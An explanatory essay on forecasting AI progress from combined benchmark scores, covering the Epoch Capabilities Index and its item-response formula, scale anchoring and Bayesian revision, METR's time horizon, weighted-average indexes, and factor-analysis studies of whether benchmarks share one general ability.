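# Forecasting AI progress from combined benchmark scores

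## The argument for forecasting from combined benchmark scores

Many forecasts of AI progress use a single score for each model. The forecaster combines a model's results on many tests into that score, plots the scores of successive models against their release dates, and extends the trend. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

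On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which received an ECI of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, pointed out that 174 is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) implied. Epoch AI puts that trend at 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini had a score of 136.6 in that month, and a line rising from there at 14 points a year reaches about 167 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was therefore roughly seven points above the trend, or half a year ahead of it. This estimate is rough because the fitted line need not pass through o1-mini and the method of calculating the scores has changed a little since then.

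Bogaart and colleagues mentioned the current discussion about AI systems speeding up AI research, then cautiously called the score "just one data point". Whether to be more or less cautious than they were when using the score to predict the next model, or AI in 2028, depends on what the score measures and what one wants to forecast.

### Why forecasters combine tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school-level word problems in mathematics. In Epoch AI's data, the first version of GPT-4 got 92% on it in March 2023, which left later models almost no room to improve. GSM8K was close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish them. The same GPT-4 got 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Scores near zero are no more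 useful for comparing models, because weak and very weak models both get them.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and careful design does little to extend that. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, considers the science test GPQA a success because it lasted about two years from late 2023. To make it last that long, its makers had to have experts try out one another's questions. His colleague Tom Adamczewski designed MirrorCode to be a very hard software test, in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Models had saturated many of the early tasks before he released it.

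A single benchmark's limited range matters more to a forecaster than to someone who only wants to know which model is better today. The benchmark yields a short record, with scores that are flat near the bottom and top of its range. A trend line fitted to the latest scores would show AI progress stopping, even if models were still improving and had only reached the top of that range.

Forecasters therefore use a combined score, one number per model calculated from its results on many benchmarks or tasks. Models evaluated on both easy and hard benchmarks link the two. In the data for Epoch AI's combined score, the ECI, GSM8K separates models that score between about 95 and 120. OTIS Mock AIME separates models above that range. Llama 3.1-405B, with an ECI of 128, got 10% on it, and o4-mini, at 143.5, got 82%. Models begin to get measurable scores on FrontierMath, which is harder still, at an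 ECI of around 140, and GPT-5, at 150, got about a quarter of it. Epoch estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a formula that converts the gap between them into an expected score. Epoch AI explained when it introduced the index that this makes it possible to compare models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark and to track trends over longer periods.

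The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. GPT-5 came out about fourteen months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fable 5.2 came out fifteen months after GPT-5 and scores 24 points higher.

### Three things a forecast may be about

People extend the ECI line to forecast different things, and much of the disagreement about the method comes from confusing them.

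One target is the next score on a known test. The forecaster reads the expected ECI for a future date off the trend, then finds the matching percentage on the curve for a test such as FrontierMath. This works best in a benchmark's middle range, but an error in the ECI forecast also changes the predicted score most there. Between the two models just mentioned, OTIS Mock AIME scores rose by four to five percentage points for every point of ECI, so a forecast that is off by three ECI points may miss the test score by fourteen percentage points.

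Another target is the date of a higher combined score. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market, is similar but fixes the date and forecasts the score. Because the score is itself the thing being forecast, the market's rules have to cover what happens if Epoch rescales the index in the meantime. Forecasts for this target already depend on how Fable 5.2 is interpreted. Someone who treats it as a lucky draw from the old trend line would expect a score of about 181 in November 2027, while someone who restarts the same slope from 174 would expect 188.

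The last target is the arrival of an ability that no test measures, such as inventing better machine-learning architectures or running a research programme without supervision. Most readers of such forecasts care mainly about this target, but forecasters have no curve from which to read the date.

### The four premises

The argument from a combined score to any of these targets has four premises.

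1. Scores on different tests move together across models, so that one number loses little.
2. The number lies on a scale with a regular past trend.
3. The trend will hold over the span of the forecast.
4. The number tracks what the forecast is about.

Forecasting a higher ECI requires only premises 2 and 3, because the ECI is itself the quantity being forecast. Forecasting a score on a known test also depends heavily on premise 1, because the forecaster has to work back from the ECI to a score on that test. Forecasting an ability that no test measures requires all four premises and depends most on premise 4.

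Premise 1 is close enough to true to be useful, but the exceptions are noticeable. Epoch AI wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the index predicts benchmark performance well, which it could not do if scores on different benchmarks were unrelated. But eight model versions in Epoch AI's data have both an OTIS Mock AIME score and an ECI between 138.0 and 138.6. Their index values are nearly the same, yet their scores on the competition problems range from 36% to 73%. The spread does not look like chance, because the four lowest are all Claude models and the four highest all come from other companies. So the index loses information about which models are good at competition mathematics. That may not matter much for a forecast of the frontier as a whole, since different companies' strengths can average out, but it matters a good deal for a forecast about one skill.

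The evidence for premise 2 is that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The earlier record is less clear, and Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023. A line's regularity can also come partly from the choice of what to plot. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Gordon Moore tracked the cost per transistor, the number of pins and the speed of logic before it became clear that the number of transistors per chip followed a regular curve, though this selection did no harm in his case.

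The record also supports premise 3 less well. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Extending the slower line from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.6 in April 2024 would have given a forecast of about 148 for November 2026, a level that GPT-5 passed in August 2025. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. So the trend is regular between changes of method, but there was no sign of the coming change in the scores before April 2024.

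Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at that kind of setting, though an acceleration would have been hard to detect anyway with only about a year of earlier data. If Epoch's explanation is right, the slope of a combined score depends partly on how closely its component tests resemble what developers currently train for.

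Premise 4 is the one that forecasters had trouble with before the index existed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew up their research agenda by the Delphi technique, which collects and compares expert opinion over several rounds. Fifteen experts answered the first questionnaire, and twelve of them then rated the resulting questions and methods from 1 to 5. They rated two ingredients of today's practice highly. Extrapolation got 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility, and combining results into metrics for comparison with humans got 4.20 for importance, third among all methods. Item response theory, the family of statistical models that ECI resembles, got a middling 3.00, but only two people rated it. The question of whether to measure tasks or abilities got 2.38 for feasibility, the second-lowest mark of any question, and below-average marks for importance. Only eight experts rated that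 question, so the exact scores mean little, but the field's early experts seem to have regarded it as both hard to settle and possible to work around.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write in the agenda that drawing a trend line is easy, and that the challenge is to find an indicator that has enough data and also signals something decision makers care about. Finding one was easier in their best example of success. In the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. The rating was the thing they wanted to forecast, so premise 4 needed no separate argument.

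### The "good enough" defence

Defenders of combined scores can concede that the ECI is coarse and that nobody has a theory of what it measures. They argue that a score can work as a predictor without a theory of intelligence, as long as it correlates with its target.

Human testing offers one precedent. Raven's Matrices ask a person to pick the piece that completes an abstract pattern. Hardly anyone needs that skill for its own sake, but scores on the test correlate with performance on quite different problems. Adam Scholl's *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) argues against forecasting from the time horizon, a related one-number measure from the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Scholl still accepts that a measure can be useful without reflecting any deep feature of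 the world. He gives Raven's Matrices as an example and says that the time horizon might turn out to be another.

A commenter on Scholl's essay offered the other precedent, which comes from AI. Training loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. It falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, and lower loss goes with better results on a very wide range of tasks. No first principle guaranteed this pattern, but researchers observed it and it proved robust enough to plan around. The commenter argued that one could have written the same sceptical essay about training loss, and that it would have been beside the point. Scholl replied that the evidence is stronger for regular loss than for regular time horizons, and that it is unclear how even the regularity of loss should constrain expectations about dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had similarly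 written in 2020 that loss extrapolates well but that what a given value implies for future tasks is poorly understood.

A test can overstate models' abilities at every date and still give the right rate of improvement. In another comment under Scholl's essay, a reader points out that the models METR tested did worse on messier tasks, but that the trend over time was similar for messy and tidy ones. If that holds generally, the gap between tests and reality delays a forecast by a fixed amount without changing its slope. Benchmarks should also be compared with the alternatives. Earlier forecasts of general machine intelligence mostly relied on expert judgement about loosely defined targets, and they did not do well. In the interview with Epoch AI, Adamczewski asks people who complain about the flaws of benchmarks to consider how unhappy they would be with no benchmarks at all.

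Arguably the best argument for forecasting from combined benchmark scores is inductive. Researchers keep creating tests for abilities that no test measured before. FrontierMath, for example, did not exist when GPT-4 came out.

When a test appears for a previously untested ability, models with higher combined scores tend to do better on it. A forecaster who has seen this happen several times has some reason to expect the same of abilities that still have no test.

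The precedents for that reasoning are correlations that researchers have checked only within particular populations. Psychologists know that scores on Raven's Matrices predict performance on other tasks because they measured both, and AI researchers know what loss correlates with because they also ran the tasks. One reply to Scholl uses the example of aliens with vastly larger working memories than ours. Working memory predicts a lot about human thinking, but it might predict almost nothing about the aliens' thinking, because something else would limit it. The models of 2028 will differ less from those of 2026 than the aliens differ from us, but the change of slope in 2024 shows that the way developers build models can shift within the period a forecast covers.

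The critics' objection is to premise 4, that the number tracks what the forecast is about. A problem can be made into a benchmark only if someone can say in advance what would count as solving it, and Scholl suspects that such problems are on the whole easier, and easier to train for, than those where nobody can. A forecast from combined scores therefore addresses which scorable tasks AI can perform rather than what it still lacks. The objection applies only when the forecast is about an ability that no test measures. Premises 1 and 2 can both be true without answering it, because scores on tests that all leave out the same thing will still move together and follow a regular line.

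## How combined scores are calculated

A model's score on a test depends on both the model's ability and the test's difficulty, so anyone who combines scores has to decide whether and how to adjust for difficulty. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the AI models' results. METR uses the time that skilled people need for each task. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, averages results without estimating difficulty. The same new model can affect these combined scores differently, and missing results distort them in different ways.

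### The formula behind the ECI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that Epoch AI uses for the ECI. Item response theory, on which the method draws, comes from educational testing, where it lets researchers compare students who took different exams. Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

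$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 145 is five points below the difficulty. Multiplying −5 by the slope gives −1, which the formula converts to an expected score of 27%. A model with an ability of 155 is five points above the difficulty and has an expected score of 73%. On a second benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 165, the same ten-point improvement raises the expected score only from 2% to 12%, so someone who followed only that benchmark would think models had improved only a little.

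The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but only over a narrow range of ECI scores.

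Abilities, difficulties and slopes can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. This takes a few seconds. They did not give the program the models' release dates or the amount of computing power that went into them, so the steady rise they found in estimated ability over time was not built into the method.

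The choice of an S-shaped curve is less well supported. Ho and colleagues began from a simpler idea, that scores rise in a straight line with ability between 0% and 100%, and used the logistic curve as a smooth version of it. The straight-line version fitted about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The two nearly agree in the middle of the range but differ near 0% and 100%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.2, going from 98% to 99% takes three and a half points of ability, compared with a fifth of a point on a straight line as steep as the middle of that curve.

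### Linking models that took different tests

Suppose an early model, A, took only an easy benchmark and got 50%, while a recent model, C, took only a hard benchmark and also got 50%. These two results don't establish which model is better. But a third model, B, took both benchmarks and got 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.2, B is ten points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and so ten points above A, and it is ten points below the hard benchmark's difficulty, and so ten points below C. C is therefore 20 points above A, although they took no benchmark in common, and the hard benchmark is 20 points harder than the easy one.

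This comparison depends entirely on B's results, which can change with the harness, the software around a model during a test, such as its tools, memory and prompts. If a better harness had given B 20% on the hard benchmark, B would be only seven points below C, and C would be 17 points above A. Every other model tested only on the hard benchmark would also drop by three points relative to A.

Differences of this kind are common in the data. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with the same set-up for every model, but takes other scores from outside sources that generally used different harnesses for different models. The best protection is many linking models, so that one odd result has little influence. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out every model with three scores or fewer. When they required less overlap, most estimates stayed similar, but more models came out far stronger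 or weaker than expected.

### Fixing the scale

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the expected scores. Neither does doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. The data therefore don't determine where zero is or how large a point is, and whoever fits the model has to choose both.

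Ho and colleagues fixed the scale with WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates very little. For the public index, Epoch AI instead anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one unit on the WinoGrande scale equals about 24 ECI points.

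The estimated abilities of the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, can change whenever Epoch AI adds results. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new data, because it fits all the models and benchmarks together, and that it may revisit the anchors. I converted the paper's figures from late 2025 into ECI points and compared them with Epoch AI's table from early September 2026. GPT-4 rose from about 125 to 126.2 and Claude Opus 4 from about 141 to 143, while OpenAI's o1-mini fell from about 138 to 136.6. The models themselves had not changed, though the two editions may not have used exactly the same versions or settings of each.

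The anchors also affect how much readers can trust the top scores, because Claude Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the estimated distance between these two anchors grew by 5% and all the other estimates stayed the same, Fable 5.2's score would drop by about one point.

### The Bayesian revision of 2026

In 2026 Epoch AI replaced this procedure with a Bayesian one. The old procedure found the single set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the scores. The new one produces thousands of sets, called draws, in proportion to how plausible each is given the scores. Epoch publishes a model's average ability across the draws as its ECI, along with a range that contains the middle 90% of its ability values.

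Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, lists better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparison of models as the benefits of the change. Better uncertainty estimates matter because the error bars in the original paper had no probability attached to them. Ho and colleagues moved one model's ability until the overall misfit rose by 5%, and used the size of that move as the length of the bar. A longer bar means the data constrain that ability less, but it does not show how likely the true value is to lie inside the bar. The new ranges do show this, as long as the formula is right.

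Comparing two models directly is useful when their ranges overlap. Epoch AI's table of early September, which appears to predate the change, put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (90% range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). The overlap does not show how likely Fable 5 is to be the better model. If Epoch has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, both scores are off in the same direction, and the error largely cancels out of the difference. With the Bayesian method, Epoch can estimate this likelihood by counting the share of draws in which Fable 5 scores higher.

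The ranges are still relative to the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch rescales every draw so that these models always get the same scores, so their scores show no uncertainty. This results from the scaling and does not mean that their abilities are known exactly.

#### Noise near the top of a benchmark

The new method also includes an explicit assumption about noise, which matters most for the strongest models. In a simplified calculation, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a model scoring 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath has an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while one scoring 95% has an ECI of 176 ± 4. The error is larger at 95% because the curve relating ability to score is so flat near the top that a small error in the score becomes a large error in ability.

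That calculation assumes scores are equally noisy everywhere on the curve. Epoch AI instead assumes that noise shrinks towards both ends, and lets each benchmark have its own noise level. If results typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, they scatter by about 4 around an expected score of 95%. This is reasonable, since scores can't go above 100%. It also makes high scores more informative than they would be with constant noise. The uncertainty about ability is 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, instead of 5.3 times as large.

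Epoch models the noise in scores with a beta distribution. Because this distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, Epoch changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

The number that Epoch substitutes for 100% can change a model's estimate. For an invented benchmark with a slope of 0.2 and a noise level of 10 percentage points, the best estimate from a perfect score alone is 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If Epoch had changed 100% to 99% instead, the estimate would be 18 points above, and with 99.99% it would be 25. A model's other scores reduce the effect, and a benchmark on which many models get 100% may end up with a different slope or noise level. But the newest models are the most likely to have several perfect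 scores, and forecasters fit their lines to those models.

#### Comparing scores from before and after

The old and new scores use the same formula and anchors, so 160 is meant to represent the same ability in both. They are not fully interchangeable, because the new method weighs noisy benchmarks differently and has a stricter entry rule. A model used to need any four scores, but now it needs at least four between 10% and 90%. Once a model qualifies, its scores outside that range count too. A ten-point gap between an old score and a new one almost certainly reflects a real difference between the models. A gap of one or two points may not, because scores moved that much between editions even under the old method. A forecaster who wants the slope of the trend should take every score from the same edition.

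### METR's time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR measures the difficulty of each task by how long skilled people take to do it, rather than estimating difficulty from AI results. The tasks are mostly in software. For tasks that nobody has completed under observation, METR uses an estimated time. It then runs each AI model on the tasks and records whether the model succeeds.

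The next step is to fit a curve for each model, with human time on a logarithmic scale, so that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_m (\log_2 h_m - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h_m$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and $\beta_m$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is always shorter.

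How much shorter the 80% horizon is depends on the model. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.6, which gives it an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Model B has a 50% horizon of 50 minutes and a $\beta$ of 1.2, so its 80% horizon is about 22 minutes. A ranks above B at 50% but below it at 80%. The ranking cannot reverse like this with the ECI, because the slope belongs to the benchmark and each model has only one score. Anyone who quotes a time horizon therefore has to give the success rate with it, and a forecast for 50% does not automatically apply to users who need a model to be right most of the time.

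A time horizon of two hours is easier to understand than a combined score of 155, which has meaning only in relation to other models' scores. But time horizons cost more to measure, because METR has to pay people to do long tasks while Epoch mostly reuses existing results, and they cover a narrower range of work. Models still rank in much the same order on both measures. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from estimated ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that have a METR horizon. On the remaining models, the line had an R² of 0.85.

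### Weighted averages

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them. For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis chooses a set of evaluations, gives each a weight, and takes the weighted average of a model's results. Anyone can check the calculation by hand, and a model's score does not change when a competitor's results are added, as it can with the ECI.

The drawback is that the score depends directly on which tests are in the index. Suppose a model gets 90%, 60% and 30% on three equally weighted tests, for an average of 60%. The first test is close to saturation, so the index's makers replace it with a harder one, on which the model gets 15%. The average is now 35%. A reader who saw only the two averages might think the developer had released a worse version of the model.

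GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index changed in this way in September 2026, within days of the model's release, when Artificial Analysis changed the index's contents in version 4.3. The model itself had not changed. Publishers have good reason to revise an index as its tests saturate, but each revision starts a new series. A trend line can span two versions only if someone has also tested the older models on the new contents.

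In the ECI, a new benchmark's extra difficulty is reflected in its own $D_b$, so adding a hard test doesn't necessarily lower any model's estimated ability. Epoch still has to choose which benchmarks to include, and its method also weights them implicitly. Ho and colleagues note that if someone arbitrarily split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, its questions would count twice. This happens because they fit the formula to each benchmark's average score. Item response theory usually uses answers to individual questions, but those are unavailable for many benchmarks.

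### Assumptions and missing results

A weighted average assumes that a percentage point on one test can make up for a percentage point on another, at a rate fixed by the weights. It also has no way to handle a missing result. Suppose a model scores 80% and 60% on two tests and would have scored 10% on a third, harder test that nobody has run. The average of the two available results is 70%, but the full average would be 50%. The publisher can leave the model out, run the missing test or fill the gap with an estimate. Artificial Analysis labels some scores, especially those of older models, as estimates that await its own evaluation, and it is unclear how it makes them. A forecaster who uses the index for a long trend line depends on those older models.

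The time horizon assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI, and that the success rate falls along a smooth curve as tasks get longer. METR runs its models on a common set of tasks, so differences in which tasks each model was tested on matter less. The bigger problem is a lack of long tasks, because tasks that take a person days are expensive to build and time. If a set had only five tasks longer than a working day, one extra success would raise the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. If a model succeeds on nearly every task, its success rate never drops to 50% within the range of the tasks, so its horizon is longer than the longest task and depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

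The ECI's main assumption is that one number describes a model well enough, which depends on how closely results on different benchmarks are correlated. If so, the formula can fill in for missing results. It often has to, because the 1,324 scores Ho and colleagues used fill only about a fifth of the table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, they dropped some at random 100 times, and the typical rate of improvement hardly changed.

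Randomly dropping scores is a mild test, though, because real gaps are not random. Developers may choose to report the benchmarks on which a new model does well. Epoch AI acknowledges this and tries to offset it with its own evaluations and with independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not the model does well. Early models also have few scores, so Epoch AI left out models from before 2023 when it launched the index. In the early September table, the 90% range is 85.6 to 103.4 for LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, and 148.6 to 150.8 for GPT-5.1.

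Missing data become a much bigger problem when researchers estimate more than one skill per model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four skills for each AI model and for groups of people. Only 6% of the possible benchmark results were available, about six scores for each test-taker. Many combinations of skills explained those scores equally well, and repeated runs of the program reached different answers. The researchers had to add assumptions, for example that a new release in a model family probably improves on the last one. One of the four skills mainly reflected older question-answering benchmarks. The eight benchmarks that defined it most clearly had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so its estimates for current models came from the added assumptions. The researchers therefore left that skill out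 of their forecasts.

Estimating a single number per model takes less data, but the data are thinnest at the frontier. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. Most of the older benchmarks, meanwhile, are too easy for the strongest models. Anthropic has had this problem with an internal version of the ECI that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of what Anthropic published about it, reports that most of the benchmarks were below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which made that model's score more uncertain. It also reports that too few results link Anthropic's own benchmarks to Epoch's public data to compare the two sets of scores directly.

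## Whether benchmarks share one general ability

A single number per model loses little information only if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and they generally do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a test made only a modest difference.

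Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI notes that such models perform differently on almost any task, so scores on different benchmarks correlate more strongly over a long period than they would among current models. This partly explains the high correlation between METR's time horizon and FrontierMath.

### How researchers look for a common factor

A correlation compares only two tests, so researchers mostly use principal component analysis or factor analysis to find out whether one dimension accounts for scores on many tests.

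Imagine a graph on which each dot is a model, with its score on one test along the bottom and its score on another up the side. If the tests are highly correlated, the dots lie close to a slanting line, and a model's position along that line gives most of the information in its two scores. Principal component analysis finds this line, which is the direction in which the models differ most. It works the same way with forty tests, when nobody can draw the graph. A model's position along the line is a weighted sum of its scores:

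$$g_m = w_1 z_{m1} + w_2 z_{m2} + \dots + w_K z_{mK}$$

Here $z_{mk}$ is the score of model $m$ on test $k$. The weights maximize the variance of $g_m$ across models, subject to their squares adding up to 1. The sum $g_m$ is the first principal component. Its share of the variance is its own variance divided by the total variance of all the tests. Further components account for the remaining variance.

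Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from:

$$z_{mk} = \lambda_k g_m + e_{mk}$$

Factor analysis models each score as a common factor $g_m$, multiplied by a loading $\lambda_k$ that describes how strongly the test depends on it, plus a remainder $e_{mk}$ specific to that test. Psychologists developed the method to study human intelligence. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) justifies using it on AI models because it separates shared variance from test-specific variance, and treats the analogy with human intelligence as mathematical rather than cognitive.

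The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they agree. If every pair of $K$ standardised tests has correlation $r$, the share is $(1 + (K-1)r)/K$. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 53% for twenty. A study with five tests will therefore tend to report a larger share than one with twenty, which makes the general factor look stronger even if the tests are equally correlated in both.

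### An example with three tests

Suppose five models, each a year newer than the last, take tests of three different abilities and get these percentages:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 11 |
| 2 | 35 | 40 | 9 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 65 | 60 | 9 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 11 |

Coding and mathematics scores rise together. Learning on the job stays at about 10%, and its small changes are noise. The variance across the five models is 562.5 for coding, 250 for mathematics and 1 for learning on the job, for a total of 813.5. The first component follows the joint rise in coding and mathematics and has a variance of 812.5, or 99.9% of the total. The learning test hardly affects this result because the models hardly differ on it. One of the three tested abilities made no progress, but someone who saw only the percentage might conclude that the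 models have a single general ability that is improving quickly.

Researchers usually standardise the scores first, subtracting each test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation so that every test has a variance of 1. Coding and mathematics, which are perfectly correlated in this example, now contribute 2 of the total variance of 3, so the first component's share falls to 67%. A second component, which consists entirely of learning on the job, accounts for the other 33%.

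The standardised scores therefore show that learning on the job is not part of the general factor, but they do not show whether it has stagnated. Standardising makes two points of noise look as large as a 60-point rise in coding. It also subtracts the mean, so the result would be the same if the scores in the third column were 91, 89, 90, 89, 91 and the models had almost solved the test.

Small changes to the third column would hide the problem again. If every model scored exactly 10%, the standard deviation would be zero and the scores couldn't be standardised. The researcher would have to drop the test, and one component would explain all the variance in the other two. If the scores instead rose by half a point per model, from 10% to 12%, they would be perfectly correlated with the other two columns. One component would then explain all the standardised variance, even though the models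 had gained 60 points in coding and only two in learning on the job.

Krakauer points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that factor analysis cannot use a saturated benchmark. It also cannot use one on which every model scores near zero. The ECI's formula has the same problem. It can fit nearly identical scores by giving the benchmark a slope near zero, but the benchmark then has almost no influence on the estimated abilities.

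If nobody had tested learning on the job, the first component would explain 100% of the variance with or without standardising the scores. No calculation on the coding and mathematics scores could show that a third ability existed.

### What the studies found

The early studies seemed to disagree about whether language models have one ability or several. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which aimed to forecast results from existing models with little compute, found that one component, roughly a weighted average of all its tests, explained nearly 80% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated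 cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) also found a strong general factor. According to Ruan and colleagues, Ilić's original version of that study reported that the factor explained 85% of the variance. The 2024 revision with Gignac gives 66%.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers presented their factors. Burnell and colleagues used rotation, which spreads the variance across several factors to make each easier to interpret, so their largest factor accounts for only 33% of the variance. But the average correlation among their 27 tasks was 0.56, and by the formula above, a first principal component would have explained at least 58% of the variance in the same data. Their three factors were also correlated with one another, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.51.

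The three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a measure for which 0.9 usually counts as acceptable, though it was based on only 29 AI models. Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor did not fit their data closely either, and they needed a second one for knowledge and reading.

More recent work also finds a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor in results from Artificial Analysis, with high loadings on every test. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor explains almost 70% of the variance. But it also finds up to three components larger than chance would produce, using parallel analysis, which compares the components with those of random data.

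| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% for one, 97% for three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for one |

All of these analyses predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

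*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the possible structures. It uses more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, to compare six theories of how the leaderboard's six benchmarks are related. The paper scores each theory on how well it predicts held-back answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90, and a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95. Six unrelated factors with no general one also scored 0.95, but they did worst at reproducing the correlations in the data. A general factor therefore seems necessary to explain why benchmark scores are correlated, while the benchmark-specific factors help to predict individual answers.

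The four thousand models provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because many entries on the leaderboard are slight variations on a few base models. Hardy and colleagues warn that these near-copies make results look more precise than they are. Ilić and Gignac addressed the same problem by cutting 3,862 models to 591 distinct ones. Their less strict selections of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results, so near-copies probably don't explain the general factor.

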